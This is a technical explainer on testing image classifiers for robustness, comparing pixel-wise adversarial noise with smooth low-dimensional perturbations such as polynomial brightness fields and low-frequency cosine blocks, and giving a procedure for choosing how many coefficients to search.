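# Testing image models with smooth low-dimensional perturbations and with pixel-wise noise

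## Robustness tests, pixel-wise noise and perturbations built from a few coefficients

A robustness test of an image classifier measures how often the model still returns the right label after someone has altered the picture. The tester can let every pixel value change on its own, or can add a pattern that a handful of numbers fixes completely. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Pixel-wise noise, meaning any perturbation that may change each value independently, whether random or optimised, has that many free numbers. A quadratic brightness field over the same picture has six. With horizontal position u and vertical position v running from −1 to 1, it adds

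$$\delta(u,v)=c_0+c_1u+c_2v+c_3u^2+c_4uv+c_5v^2$$

to all three colour channels at each point. Raising $c_0$ brightens the whole picture, $c_1$ tilts the brightness from left to right, and the squared terms lighten or darken the edges relative to the middle. Searching over six numbers is much cheaper than searching over 150,528, and a person can read the answer off ("it fails when the left side is dark"). In exchange the tester gives up nearly every way in which the picture could have changed.

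### Size, goal and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to a picture x, chosen so that the model mislabels x + δ although a person would still give it the old label. Most work measures the size of δ with one of the norms that Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms. Brightening all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 12, so a result is nearly meaningless without its norm. The budget, ε, is the largest size the tester allows.

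Any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted test, while a targeted test requires one particular wrong label, which is harder to produce. The difficulty also depends on the target label, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

The tester's access to the model also matters. White-box testers know the model and can compute its gradients, while black-box testers can only send inputs, called queries, and look at the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just a label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 100,000 queries as not unusual for a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts the typical figure for recent methods below 1,000. Such figures need to be compared with care because papers can count queries differently. *Adversarial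 Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds forward and backward passes together, so computing one gradient counts as two queries.

A black-box tester can also skip the search and rely on transfer. A perturbation transfers when it is made on one model and also causes errors on another. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many images.

### The standard pixel-wise methods

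**Random noise** is the obvious thing to try and a weak test. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the reason with a linear model. Suppose a score is the sum of n pixel values, each with a weight of size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score shifts by εmn. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only about εm√n. For 150,528 values the ratio between the two is √n, or roughly 388. (For six coefficients of equal influence the same arithmetic gives √6, about 2.4, so random draws are a far more respectable search there.)

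**The one-step sign method**, which the same paper introduced, exploits this directly. The tester computes the gradient of the model's loss L, the quantity that training drives down, with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where y is the correct label. It costs one gradient. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it alone. A model can pass because its gradient right at the image points somewhere useless (gradient masking), while errors remain within the budget.

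**Projected gradient descent** takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For ℓ∞ that means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

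Mądry and colleagues used the same search for adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images made to mislead it. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the loss that the search maximises over δ. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 87.3% accurate on clean images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its measured accuracy depended on how much effort the tester put into the search: 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. They conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better. Later work has found room for improvement by pooling attacks. Scionis and colleagues did this and matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended models under ℓ2.

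**The Carlini–Wagner method** turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p+\lambda f(x+\delta),$$

where f is positive while the target class still trails some other class and zero once it leads. Too small a weight λ and the attack rarely succeeds; too large and the search ignores size. Carlini and Wagner therefore found the smallest workable λ by binary search. Comparing versions of f, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, which gives an idea of the price.

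### Replacing pixels with coefficients

The six-term field is one case of a general form. Write the perturbation as a column of d pixel changes. A linear basis family is a set of m fixed patterns, stored as the columns of a d × m matrix B, and the perturbation is their weighted sum:

$$\delta=Bc.$$

The tester searches over the coefficients c, so m is the search dimension. For the brightness field, d is 150,528 and m is 6. Other families use cosine waves as the columns of B. If B is the identity matrix, with one column per pixel value, the perturbation is pixel-wise noise. A white-box tester computes the pixel gradient $\nabla_x L$ as before, then multiplies it once by $B^\top$ to get the gradient with respect to the coefficients.

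Rotation, blur and lighting changes do not fit this form. Doubling a rotation angle, for example, does not double the pixel changes. For these perturbations, δ = g(θ), where g is a nonlinear function of a few parameters θ, and the chain rule gives the gradient if g is differentiable. The function g usually also depends on the image. A five-degree rotation changes the pixels of a portrait and a street scene differently, whereas a given c adds the same pattern to both, except where values are clipped to the valid range.

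*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) was an early proposal to perturb the physical parameters of a scene, such as its lighting, instead of individual pixels. A norm-ball is the set of all perturbations up to a given size. Liu and colleagues objected to pixel norm-balls because small independent pixel changes don't correspond to anything that happens when a camera records a scene. Their parametric norm-balls limit the change in the physical parameters instead. With their differentiable renderer, which draws a 3D scene and computes how each pixel responds to each parameter, they ran gradient descent on 49 lighting coefficients per colour channel, 147 in all. A search normally took fewer than ten steps. Lighting found on a ResNet also fooled other networks, with success rates from 43.5% on DenseNet to 81.2% on AlexNet. With a skylight model that had only three parameters,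 failures still existed but were harder to find.

The paper also tests the networks on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone averaged 4.6% accuracy. Adding 100 rendered images under random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 under adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. Comparing these last two figures shows the effect of adversarial lighting best, because both groups of networks had the extra rendered images. The test covers only one kind of object in one laboratory, and the paper calls the experiments preliminary.

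Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel norms match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That is plausible for an attacker who can do more than make small changes to pixels, but the argument does not apply to a small family of perturbations with the same size limit. The six-coefficient fields of size at most ε are a tiny subset of all perturbations of size at most ε, so a model can fail somewhere in the full set and still pass on every one of these fields. However, a model with no failures in the pixel norm-ball also has none among the fields inside it.

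A tester who perturbs coefficients can limit either the coefficient changes, $\|c\|$, or the resulting pixel changes, $\|Bc\|$. Liu and colleagues limited the change in each lighting coefficient in θ to 0.1. The two norms are equal if both are ℓ2 and the columns of B are orthonormal, but in general they differ.

### Few parameters, smoothness and realism

"Low-dimensional", "smooth" and "natural" describe different properties of a perturbation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A fixed picture of television static, multiplied by one adjustable strength, has a search dimension of 1 but is very rough. Perturbations built from the 56 × 56 longest cosine waves in each colour channel have no fine detail, but the tester has 9,408 numbers to search over.

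Realism is also separate from smoothness and the number of parameters. Real cameras produce sensor noise, which is rough and pixel-wise. The quadratic brightness field is smooth and has six parameters, but it adds as much light to a black coat as to a white wall, whereas a real lamp would scale the light each surface reflects. Physical parameters can also be numerous. Besides lighting, Liu and colleagues perturbed the shapes of objects, using meshes of more than 10,000 points with three coordinates each.

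A paper that reports "smooth, realistic, low-dimensional" failures should give evidence for each of the three properties, because the value of m establishes only that the perturbations are low-dimensional.

### What the tester wants to know

To find the worst case within a budget, the tester maximises the loss over all allowed perturbations. Carlini and colleagues give a reason for doing so even where no attacker exists: if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search aimed at failure might find it. However, a search that finds nothing proves little, since a better one may succeed.

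**The failures likely in use.** Here the tester needs a probability distribution over perturbations, and the answer is the chance that the label stays correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call this probabilistic robustness and write it as

$$PR(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where f(·) is now the label the model returns and P is the distribution. Estimating it can be as simple as drawing a few hundred samples, although very rare failures need more. Choosing P is the hard part, and it is where few parameters help most: an engineer can say how much the exposure of a camera varies over a day, and can hardly say the same of 150,528 separate values.

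Across 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved both worst-case robustness and this probability, but somewhat lowered clean accuracy. Training aimed at the probability preserved more clean accuracy but improved worst-case robustness less. A good score on one measure therefore does not establish that a model will score well on the other.

Much current testing of this kind varies one or a few parameters. *TestifAI* (2026) covers brightness, zoom, motion blur and shear on handwritten digits, and also tests models for small photographs and German traffic signs. Accuracy fell further and varied more as more perturbations were combined, so testing each one alone would have overestimated the models' robustness. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) gives each perturbation one key parameter with a stated range, and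 applies the perturbations to large pretrained image models that other systems build on.

A tester may care more about what causes a model's failures than about how often it fails. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) represents the altered picture as a function T(x, ξ), where the picture x is fixed and the parameters ξ vary at random. It then computes Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the model's output among the parameters and their interactions. For the brightness field, the indices might attribute most of the variance to the left–right tilt and hardly any to the overall level. The indices depend on the ranges chosen for ξ, because a parameter allowed to vary widely tends to account for more of the variance.

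### Accuracy against perturbation size

The basic output of a test is a curve, with the size of the perturbation on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. For the worst case, Scionis and colleagues define it through the smallest perturbation δ* that causes an error on each of N test images:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\|\delta^\star(x_i)\|_p>\varepsilon\big].$$

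The bracket equals 1 when the model classifies the image correctly under every perturbation within budget ε, and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 the curve gives ordinary clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the fraction of correctly classified images that the perturbation makes the model misclassify, and it equals 1 − ρ(ε)/ρ(0). Because a search may miss δ*, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

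With a minimum-norm method, the tester can get the whole curve from one run per image by recording the distances and sorting them. Mądry and colleagues' method works at a fixed budget ε, so the tester must repeat it for each ε or run a binary search for each image. Modas (2022) compares the two formulations in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* and notes that the minimum-norm version measures the distance from an image to the model's decision boundary.

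*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presented such curves as its main results, keeping the number of iterations or queries constant across budgets. Many later rankings still quote accuracy at a single ε, although the curves can cross, so the order of the models can depend on the ε chosen. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its usual value, 17 defended CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

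Testers can also use the curve to spot faulty tests. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack's success rate should never drop as the budget grows, and that every attack should succeed when there is no limit on size. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, a tester can turn any picture plain grey, so accuracy better than guessing there means the search for perturbations is faulty.

The requirement that an attack eventually succeed as its budget grows does not apply to every small family of perturbations. A strong enough brightness field turns every picture white, so accuracy must fall. Rotation is limited to 360 degrees, so an accuracy curve that levels off at 60% may be correct. When a basis family and pixel-wise noise share a norm, their curves can also be checked against each other, because at any budget the true worst-case accuracy for the family cannot be lower than that for pixel-wise noise.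 If the measured accuracy is lower for the family, the pixel-wise search was too weak.

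## Deciding how many coefficients to use

Restricting the search to a small family of patterns makes the test weaker, but a black-box tester gets something back. With the same number of queries, it is easier to find out which way the loss rises among 2,000 coefficients than among 150,000 pixel values. Both the loss and the gain depend on the energy share s, the fraction of the squared length of the model's gradient that lies inside the searched subspace. If g is the pixel gradient and the columns of B are orthonormal,

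$$s=\frac{\|B^\top g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

When s = 1, the subspace contains the whole gradient, and when s = 0, small moves within the subspace leave the loss unchanged to first order. The six terms of the quadratic brightness field are not orthonormal, but a QR decomposition gives an orthonormal basis for the same set of fields, with different coefficients.

### The gain: a better estimate of the gradient

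Suppose the tester sees confidence scores, and so can compute the loss, but has no gradients. Nudging the picture a small distance σ along a random unit direction u and dividing the change in loss by σ gives roughly u·g, the slope in that direction. The tester does this for q random directions and adds them up, each weighted by its slope:

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i.$$

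If the directions are perpendicular to one another, ĝ is (up to scale) the projection of g onto a random q-dimensional slice of the subspace. Such a slice catches on average q/m of the squared length of any fixed vector in an m-dimensional space. The estimate therefore has a cosine of about √(q/m) with the part of the gradient inside the subspace. That part has a cosine of √s with the whole gradient, so

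$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{s\,q}{m}}.$$

Searching all the pixels means s = 1 and m = d, so the cosine is √(q/d). Restricting the search to m coefficients multiplies this cosine by √(sd/m), which helps only if s exceeds m/d.

This assumes that q is much smaller than m. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the exact error for independent probes from any distribution of directions. Putting a uniform m-dimensional subspace into their formula shows that the estimate, after the best rescaling, recovers this fraction of the gradient's squared length:

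$$\frac{s\,q}{m+q-1}.$$

The break-even share is then (m + q − 1)/(d + q − 1), which rises with q, the number of probes per gradient. For 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, it is 0.016 with 100 probes and 0.077 with 10,000. A tester with plenty of queries therefore has less reason to restrict the search. White-box testers get the exact gradient from a single query, so they restrict the search only for other purposes, such as realism or readable failures.

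If the model returns only a label, the same rule holds with a slightly smaller constant. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that the expected cosine at the decision boundary approaches c√s·√(q/m) as the probes shrink, where c lies between 2/π and 1. For 100 queries over all 150,528 values, they estimated a cosine of about 0.02. In their experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions held half the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length, which gives a gain of √(0.25 × 16) = 2 under the formula. They reported a cosine of around 0.06 for the subspace, a threefold gain, but the upper limit from their theorem is 0.052 for these values, so it is safer to plan for a twofold gain.

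Choosing the subspace at random gives no advantage. Drawing a random subspace for a fixed gradient is equivalent, up to a rotation, to drawing a random gradient direction for m fixed coordinates. Each coordinate of a random unit vector holds 1/d of the squared length on average, so m of them hold m/d, which is exactly the break-even share. *Subspace Attack* (2019) tried random subspaces on CIFAR-10 before using better-chosen ones.

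### The cost: a larger perturbation

For a linear classifier the cost is exact. Let the correct class lead some rival by a score gap M, and let w be the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels. (With two classes, w and the loss gradient lie along the same line, so they have the same energy share.) A perturbation of ℓ2 size ρ can shrink the gap by at most ρ‖w‖, and the smallest one that succeeds has size M/‖w‖. Inside the subspace only the projected part of w counts, so the smallest size becomes

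$$\frac{M}{\|B^\top w\|_2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\cdot\frac{M}{\|w\|_2}.$$

A share of one half makes the perturbation 41% larger, a quarter makes it twice as large, and one hundredth makes it ten times as large. With many classes, each incorrect class has its own w and its own share, so the class that needs the smallest perturbation inside the subspace may differ from the one that needs the smallest perturbation overall.

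The energy share applies only to the ℓ2 norm. Under ℓ∞, the smallest pixel-wise perturbation of a linear classifier has size M/‖w‖₁. The smallest perturbation restricted to fields of the form Bc has size M divided by the largest value of w·Bc over fields that change no pixel by more than 1. Finding that value is a linear program in m variables, which is easy to solve when there are only a few coefficients.

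For random subspaces, a share of about m/d implies a cost of about √(d/m). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this into a theorem. Write r* for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label and r*_S for the smallest one inside a random m-dimensional subspace S. For an affine classifier (linear scores plus constants) with K classes and any δ > 0,

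$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\tfrac dm}\,\|r^*\|_2\;\le\;\|r^*_S\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\tfrac dm}\,\|r^*\|_2$$

with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, where

$$\zeta_1=\Big(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}+\tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \zeta_2=\Big(\max\big(\tfrac1e\delta^{2/m},\,1-\sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\big)\Big)^{-1}.$$

The constants depend heavily on m but not on d. With 1,000 classes and 99% certainty, δ is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A perturbation in a random subspace of 2,352 dimensions must then be between 7.4 and 8.6 times as large as the unrestricted one, close to √64 = 8. For six dimensions, the bounds are 56 and about 2,000 times, too far apart to help in planning a test.

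Real networks have curved decision boundaries, and the theorem extends to them if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. They take the tightest spot on either side, and the curvature κ is one over that ball's radius. For every rival class whose boundary lies reasonably near, with r_k the smallest perturbation that reaches it, they require

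$$\kappa_k\,\|r_k\|_2\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac md.$$

The lower bound is then multiplied by 0.875 and the upper bound by 1.45, and the probability that they hold becomes 1 − 4(K + 2)δ. The condition becomes stricter as m shrinks, because the perturbation is longer and the boundary has more room to curve over that distance. At m = d/64, the ball's radius must be at least about 320 times the distance to the boundary.

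That condition is hard to check for a network with 150,528 inputs, so they checked the prediction instead. For 1,000 random images per network, with a new random subspace for each image, they divided the measured ratio of sizes by √(d/m). The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for every m between d/4 and d/100, on two small LeNet networks and on VGG-F and VGG-19, which were large for their time. For the large networks, individual images were also close to the average, with a standard deviation of at most 0.08.

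Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, carried the rule over to success rates and to other norms. They found that success under projected gradient descent depends on the budget ε and the dimension m almost entirely through the product

$$\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac md\Big)^{1-1/p}$$

for an ℓp budget with p > 1. With a random 1/64 of the dimensions, a tester therefore needs 8 times the budget under ℓ2 and 64 times the budget under ℓ∞ for the same success rate. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), success dropped markedly only once m fell below about a tenth of d. That threshold comes from random subspaces, many of them just random selections of pixel values, so it is no guide to how many cosine waves a tester needs.

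### How much a low-frequency block costs in practice

Smooth patterns can do far better than random ones because gradients are not random. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran the Carlini–Wagner method on low-frequency blocks, keeping the coefficients of the longest cosine waves and setting all others to zero. A ratio of r = 1/8 keeps 28 × 28 coefficients in each of three colour channels, or 2,352 in all. They report mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 size divided by d.

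| Coefficients (m) | m/d | Success rate | Mean squared error | Relative to all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 2,352 | 1/64 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |
| 588 | 1/256 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 |
| 147 | 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 |

If size grows by a factor of 1/√s, mean squared error grows by a factor of 1/s, so the second row implies an energy share s of 2.78/6.94, or about 0.40. For a random subspace of that dimension, the share would be 1/64, or about 0.016. The typical perturbation's ℓ2 norm grew from about 2.0 to 3.2, compared with the 16 it would have reached with a random subspace.

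The bottom row shows a lower average error for 147 coefficients than for 588, although the 147 waves are all among the 588 and no image can have a smaller minimum perturbation in the smaller block. The average is lower because it covers only the successes. At 147 coefficients, it leaves out 44% of the images, presumably those that would have needed the largest perturbations. The implied share of 0.18 for 147 coefficients is therefore worthless, and the 0.17 for 588 is probably somewhat too high. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing only images that succeed at every m, or by reporting the median over all images with failures counted as infinitely large.

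A linear classifier would produce no dropouts, since any subspace with a non-zero share eventually reaches the boundary. A real search could fail for reasons that the linear approximation leaves out. The gradient changes direction as the image changes, so a direction that looked promising at the start may stop working halfway. Pixel values also reach their limits at black or white, and the search has a limited number of steps, so it may end before finding a perturbation that exists.

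These effects also mean that 0.40 is an effective share fitted to finished perturbations, not a direct measurement of the gradient. Li and colleagues measured a share of only 0.25 in a subspace with four times as many dimensions, though they used a different network (a ResNet-18) and do not say which of their subspaces they measured. The measured share may be lower because the fine-grained part of the gradient changes quickly from point to point, so that it counts fully in a measurement at one point but contributes less along a whole search path. If so, the gradient share understates how well smooth perturbations do.

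Guo and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random noise added, drawing each perturbation uniformly from a sphere inside the block. For ℓ2 sizes up to 20, the area under the curve of success against perturbation size was largest near r = 1/8 and smallest at r = 1, which is ordinary pixel-wise noise. The linear approximation explains most of this difference. A random perturbation of size ρ inside the block typically shifts the loss by ρ‖g‖√(s/m), which is larger than the shift from pixel-wise noise by the same factor as before, √(sd/m), or about 5 for a share of 0.40.

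But the same arithmetic gives a factor of 6.6 for 588 coefficients, which predicts that r = 1/16 should have performed best. Either the images missing from the 588 row inflate its share, or the boundary is too curved at these sizes for the rule to rank neighbouring blocks. A tester can use the rule to predict that 2,352 well-chosen waves will work better than 150,528 pixels, but not to choose between 2,352 and 588.

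The best block also depends on the data. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary separately within low, middle and high frequencies. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet, the boundary was near along low frequencies and far along high ones, but on CIFAR-10 the distances were much more even. If the distances were perfectly even, a low-frequency block would be no better than a random subspace, so a ratio taken from ImageNet may help little on CIFAR-10.

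How the model was trained also matters. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that averaging gradients over randomly resized copies of a picture reduces their variance for ordinarily trained models, but adversarially trained models have little gradient noise to average away. Dropping a gradient's high frequencies is related to smoothing it, so a block size tuned on an ordinarily trained model needs checking again on an adversarially trained one.

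### Whether perturbations are low-rank anyway

If adversarial perturbations always lay in some small subspace, the tester could look for that subspace instead of choosing m. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that perturbations are inherently low-rank, and offer both a proof and measurements.

The proof starts from the Jacobian J(x), the matrix whose C rows are the pixel gradients of the C class scores. Near x the scores are approximately linear. The smallest perturbation that swaps the correct class y for its closest rival k is then

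$$\delta^*=\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad w=J_k(x)-J_y(x).$$

Since w is a difference of two rows of J(x), δ* lies in the row space of J(x), which has at most C dimensions. Each gradient step of an iterative attack has the form J(x + δ_t)ᵀv_t, so it also lies in a space of at most C dimensions.

This argument holds for one picture at a time. Each picture has its own Jacobian, and the argument doesn't show that the row spaces of different pictures overlap. With 1,000 classes, the row spaces of 151 pictures could together span all 150,528 dimensions. The Jacobian also changes during the attack, so after T steps the perturbation can lie in a space of up to TC dimensions. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the standard attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which generally takes the step out of the row space. The bound also doesn't help a black-box tester, who would need the model's gradients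 to know which C dimensions to search.

The measurements use "rank" in a different sense. Liu, Shi and colleagues treated each colour channel as a matrix and compared its singular values before and after an attack, as *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) had done. Across 1,000 images per setting, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero for ImageNet models and about 80% for CUB-200, a bird dataset. When they rebuilt Carlini–Wagner perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values, the median ℓ2 size was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals.

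The perturbations are compressible, but less than you might expect from the term "low-rank". A fifth of 224 singular values is about 45, and a 224 × 224 matrix of rank 45 has 45 × (224 + 224 − 45) = 18,135 free parameters. Three channels have about 54,000, more than a third of the original 150,528. Matrices of rank 45 do not form a linear subspace, because adding two of them can give a matrix of rank 90. They also need not be smooth, since multiplying a random column by a random row gives a rank-1 matrix that looks like a jagged plaid.

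The right test for one fixed subspace compares gradients across images. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, scale each image's gradient to unit length and compute the covariance matrix of these directions. The eigenvectors with the m largest eigenvalues span their candidate subspace. If those eigenvalues add up to s_m, then for any α below √s_m, the fraction of images whose gradient has at least α of its length inside the subspace is at least

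$$1-\frac{1-s_m}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

For example, if s_m is 0.8, at least 60% of images have an energy share of one half or more. Whether a small m gives a sum that large has to be measured for each model.

Images appear to share some of their gradient directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) collected the smallest perturbations that fooled CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, on many images. They scaled these to unit length and found that the singular values of the collection fell off quickly. A random vector from the span of the top 100 directions did not fool the network on most new images, but it did on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space.

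Liu, Shi and colleagues' own comparison is less encouraging for a fixed linear subspace. They took 9,024 principal components from the gradients of 9,000 images on a DenseNet-121, and a black-box attack restricted to those components did about as well as the unrestricted attack. But 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so the components didn't compress the gradients at all unless they were computed separately for each colour channel. An attack using a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the same gradients did much better. Li and colleagues did get an improvement from principal components in 2020, on other models. The theorem and the singular values don't resolve that disagreement, and a tester who wants one set of patterns for all images still has to choose m.

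### A procedure for choosing m

The fraction sq/(m + q − 1) already combines the gain and the cost, since a better-aligned step raises the loss more for the same size. Its square root is roughly the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient. Taking the shares that Guo and colleagues' figures imply, 0.40 and 0.17, gives these values:

| Coefficients (m) | 100 probes per gradient | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes | Exact gradient |
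|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2,352 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 588 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The best number of coefficients, m, depends on how many probes the tester can run. Of the values tested, 588 works best at 100 probes and 2,352 at both 1,000 and 10,000. With an exact gradient, the full set of pixels works best. The shares are too rough for small differences between them to be reliable, but the pattern suggests the following order of work.

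1. See whether the purpose of the test settles m. An engineer who wants to know about uneven lighting may need the six-term brightness field and nothing finer. The energy share then only tells them how large the fields must be. With a share of 0.01, for instance, they should expect to need about ten times the ℓ2 size of pixel-wise noise.

2. Measure the share on a hundred or so correctly classified images. With gradients, one per image is enough for every block size, because low-frequency blocks are nested: transform the gradient into cosine coefficients, square them and add them up from the longest wave outwards. Look at the spread over images as well as the average, since a decent average can hide a group of images with almost no share.

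3. If the model gives scores but no gradients, estimate the share from queries. Cheng and colleagues estimate the squared length of the gradient as d times the average squared slope along random directions. The same trick inside the subspace, with m in place of d, gives the numerator. With 100 directions for each, the ratio for a single image is off by about 20%, which averages out over the pilot set. A stand-in model with known gradients is cheaper, but its shares may differ from those of the model under test.

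4. Drop any m whose share is close to m/d, and use the formula to pick the best of the rest for the available number of probes. A white-box tester can instead take the smallest m for which 1/√s times the usual pixel-wise size still fits the budget.

5. Run the real search on the pilot images at that m, at a quarter of it and at four times it, with the same norm, budget and number of queries. This step catches what the linear approximation misses. In Guo and colleagues' label-only attack, larger blocks made fast early progress and then stalled, while smaller ones were slower and ended with smaller perturbations. A formula for a single gradient estimate does not predict that. They ended up letting an automatic tuner choose the ratio for each image.

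When m is too small, the success rate levels off below 100% however large the budget, or quadrupling m still shrinks the perturbations a great deal. A falling average size together with a falling success rate, as in the 147-coefficient row, points the same way. (Families with a natural limit, such as rotation, are the exception.)

When m is too large for the available queries, the search finds bigger perturbations in the larger block than in a smaller block inside it. The true minimum for the larger block cannot exceed the minimum for the smaller one, so the search has missed it. Other warning signs are repeated runs on one image that end at very different perturbation sizes, and a fourfold increase in m that uses more queries without changing the success rate.

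A block that passes these checks may still succeed because it has few coefficients rather than because it is smooth. A fair comparison therefore also needs a control with the same number of randomly chosen frequencies.

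## Building polynomial perturbations

The quadratic brightness field has six coefficients because there are six products of u and v with a total power of at most two. A polynomial field of degree D includes every product up to total power D:

$$p(u,v)=\sum_{i+j\le D}a_{ij}\,u^iv^j.$$

This gives (D+1)(D+2)/2 coefficients, or 6 for D = 2, 10 for D = 3 and 66 for D = 10. Giving each colour channel its own polynomial lets the tester shift colours too, and triples the counts to 18, 30 and 198. Polynomials suit changes that vary slowly across the whole picture, such as uneven lighting, the dark corners a lens produces, or the bias field of a medical scanner, a gradual variation in brightness unrelated to the patient.

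### Keeping the field within the budget

The choice of coordinates matters more than it seems. If a tester numbers the columns from 0 to 223 and uses those numbers as u, the term u¹⁰ reaches about 3 × 10²³ at the far edge. With both coordinates scaled to run from −1 to 1, no product exceeds 1 in absolute value, so

$$|p(u,v)|\le\sum_{i+j\le D}|a_{ij}|.$$

Any field whose absolute coefficients add up to at most ε therefore meets an ℓ∞ budget of ε at every pixel.

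Take a budget of 8/255 and measure brightness in units of 1/255. The field

$$p=-2+3u+u^2-uv+v^2$$

has absolute coefficients that add up to exactly 8. It darkens the left of the picture and brightens the right. Its highest value is 4, at the corner (1, −1), and its lowest is −4.25, on the left edge at v = −0.5. The field therefore uses barely half of its budget. Multiplying every coefficient by 8/4.25, or about 1.88, brings the lowest point to −8. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the enlarged field has an ℓ2 size of about 6.4, against about 12 for a uniform shift of 8/255.

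The sum is a safe limit, but it is often larger than the polynomial's true maximum. Evaluating the polynomial at all 50,176 positions takes very little computation, so a tester should find the maximum that way and rescale the polynomial before comparing it with anything else.

Saving the result as an 8-bit image also changes it, because the field is rounded to whole steps of 1/255. The enlarged example becomes a set of regions with constant values, and a field that stays below half a step disappears. The final result of a search over unrounded values should therefore be checked on the saved file.

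### Adding the field or multiplying by it

To imitate a change in lighting, which scales the light each surface reflects, the tester can multiply instead of adding:

$$x'=x\,e^{p(u,v)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log x'=\log x+p(u,v).$$

The polynomial is still a sum of terms, but it now adds to the logarithm of the picture. A coefficient of 0.1 on u brightens the right edge by 10.5% and darkens the left edge by 9.5%, and black pixels stay black. (In code it is better to multiply by the exponential than to take logarithms, because a black pixel has no logarithm.)

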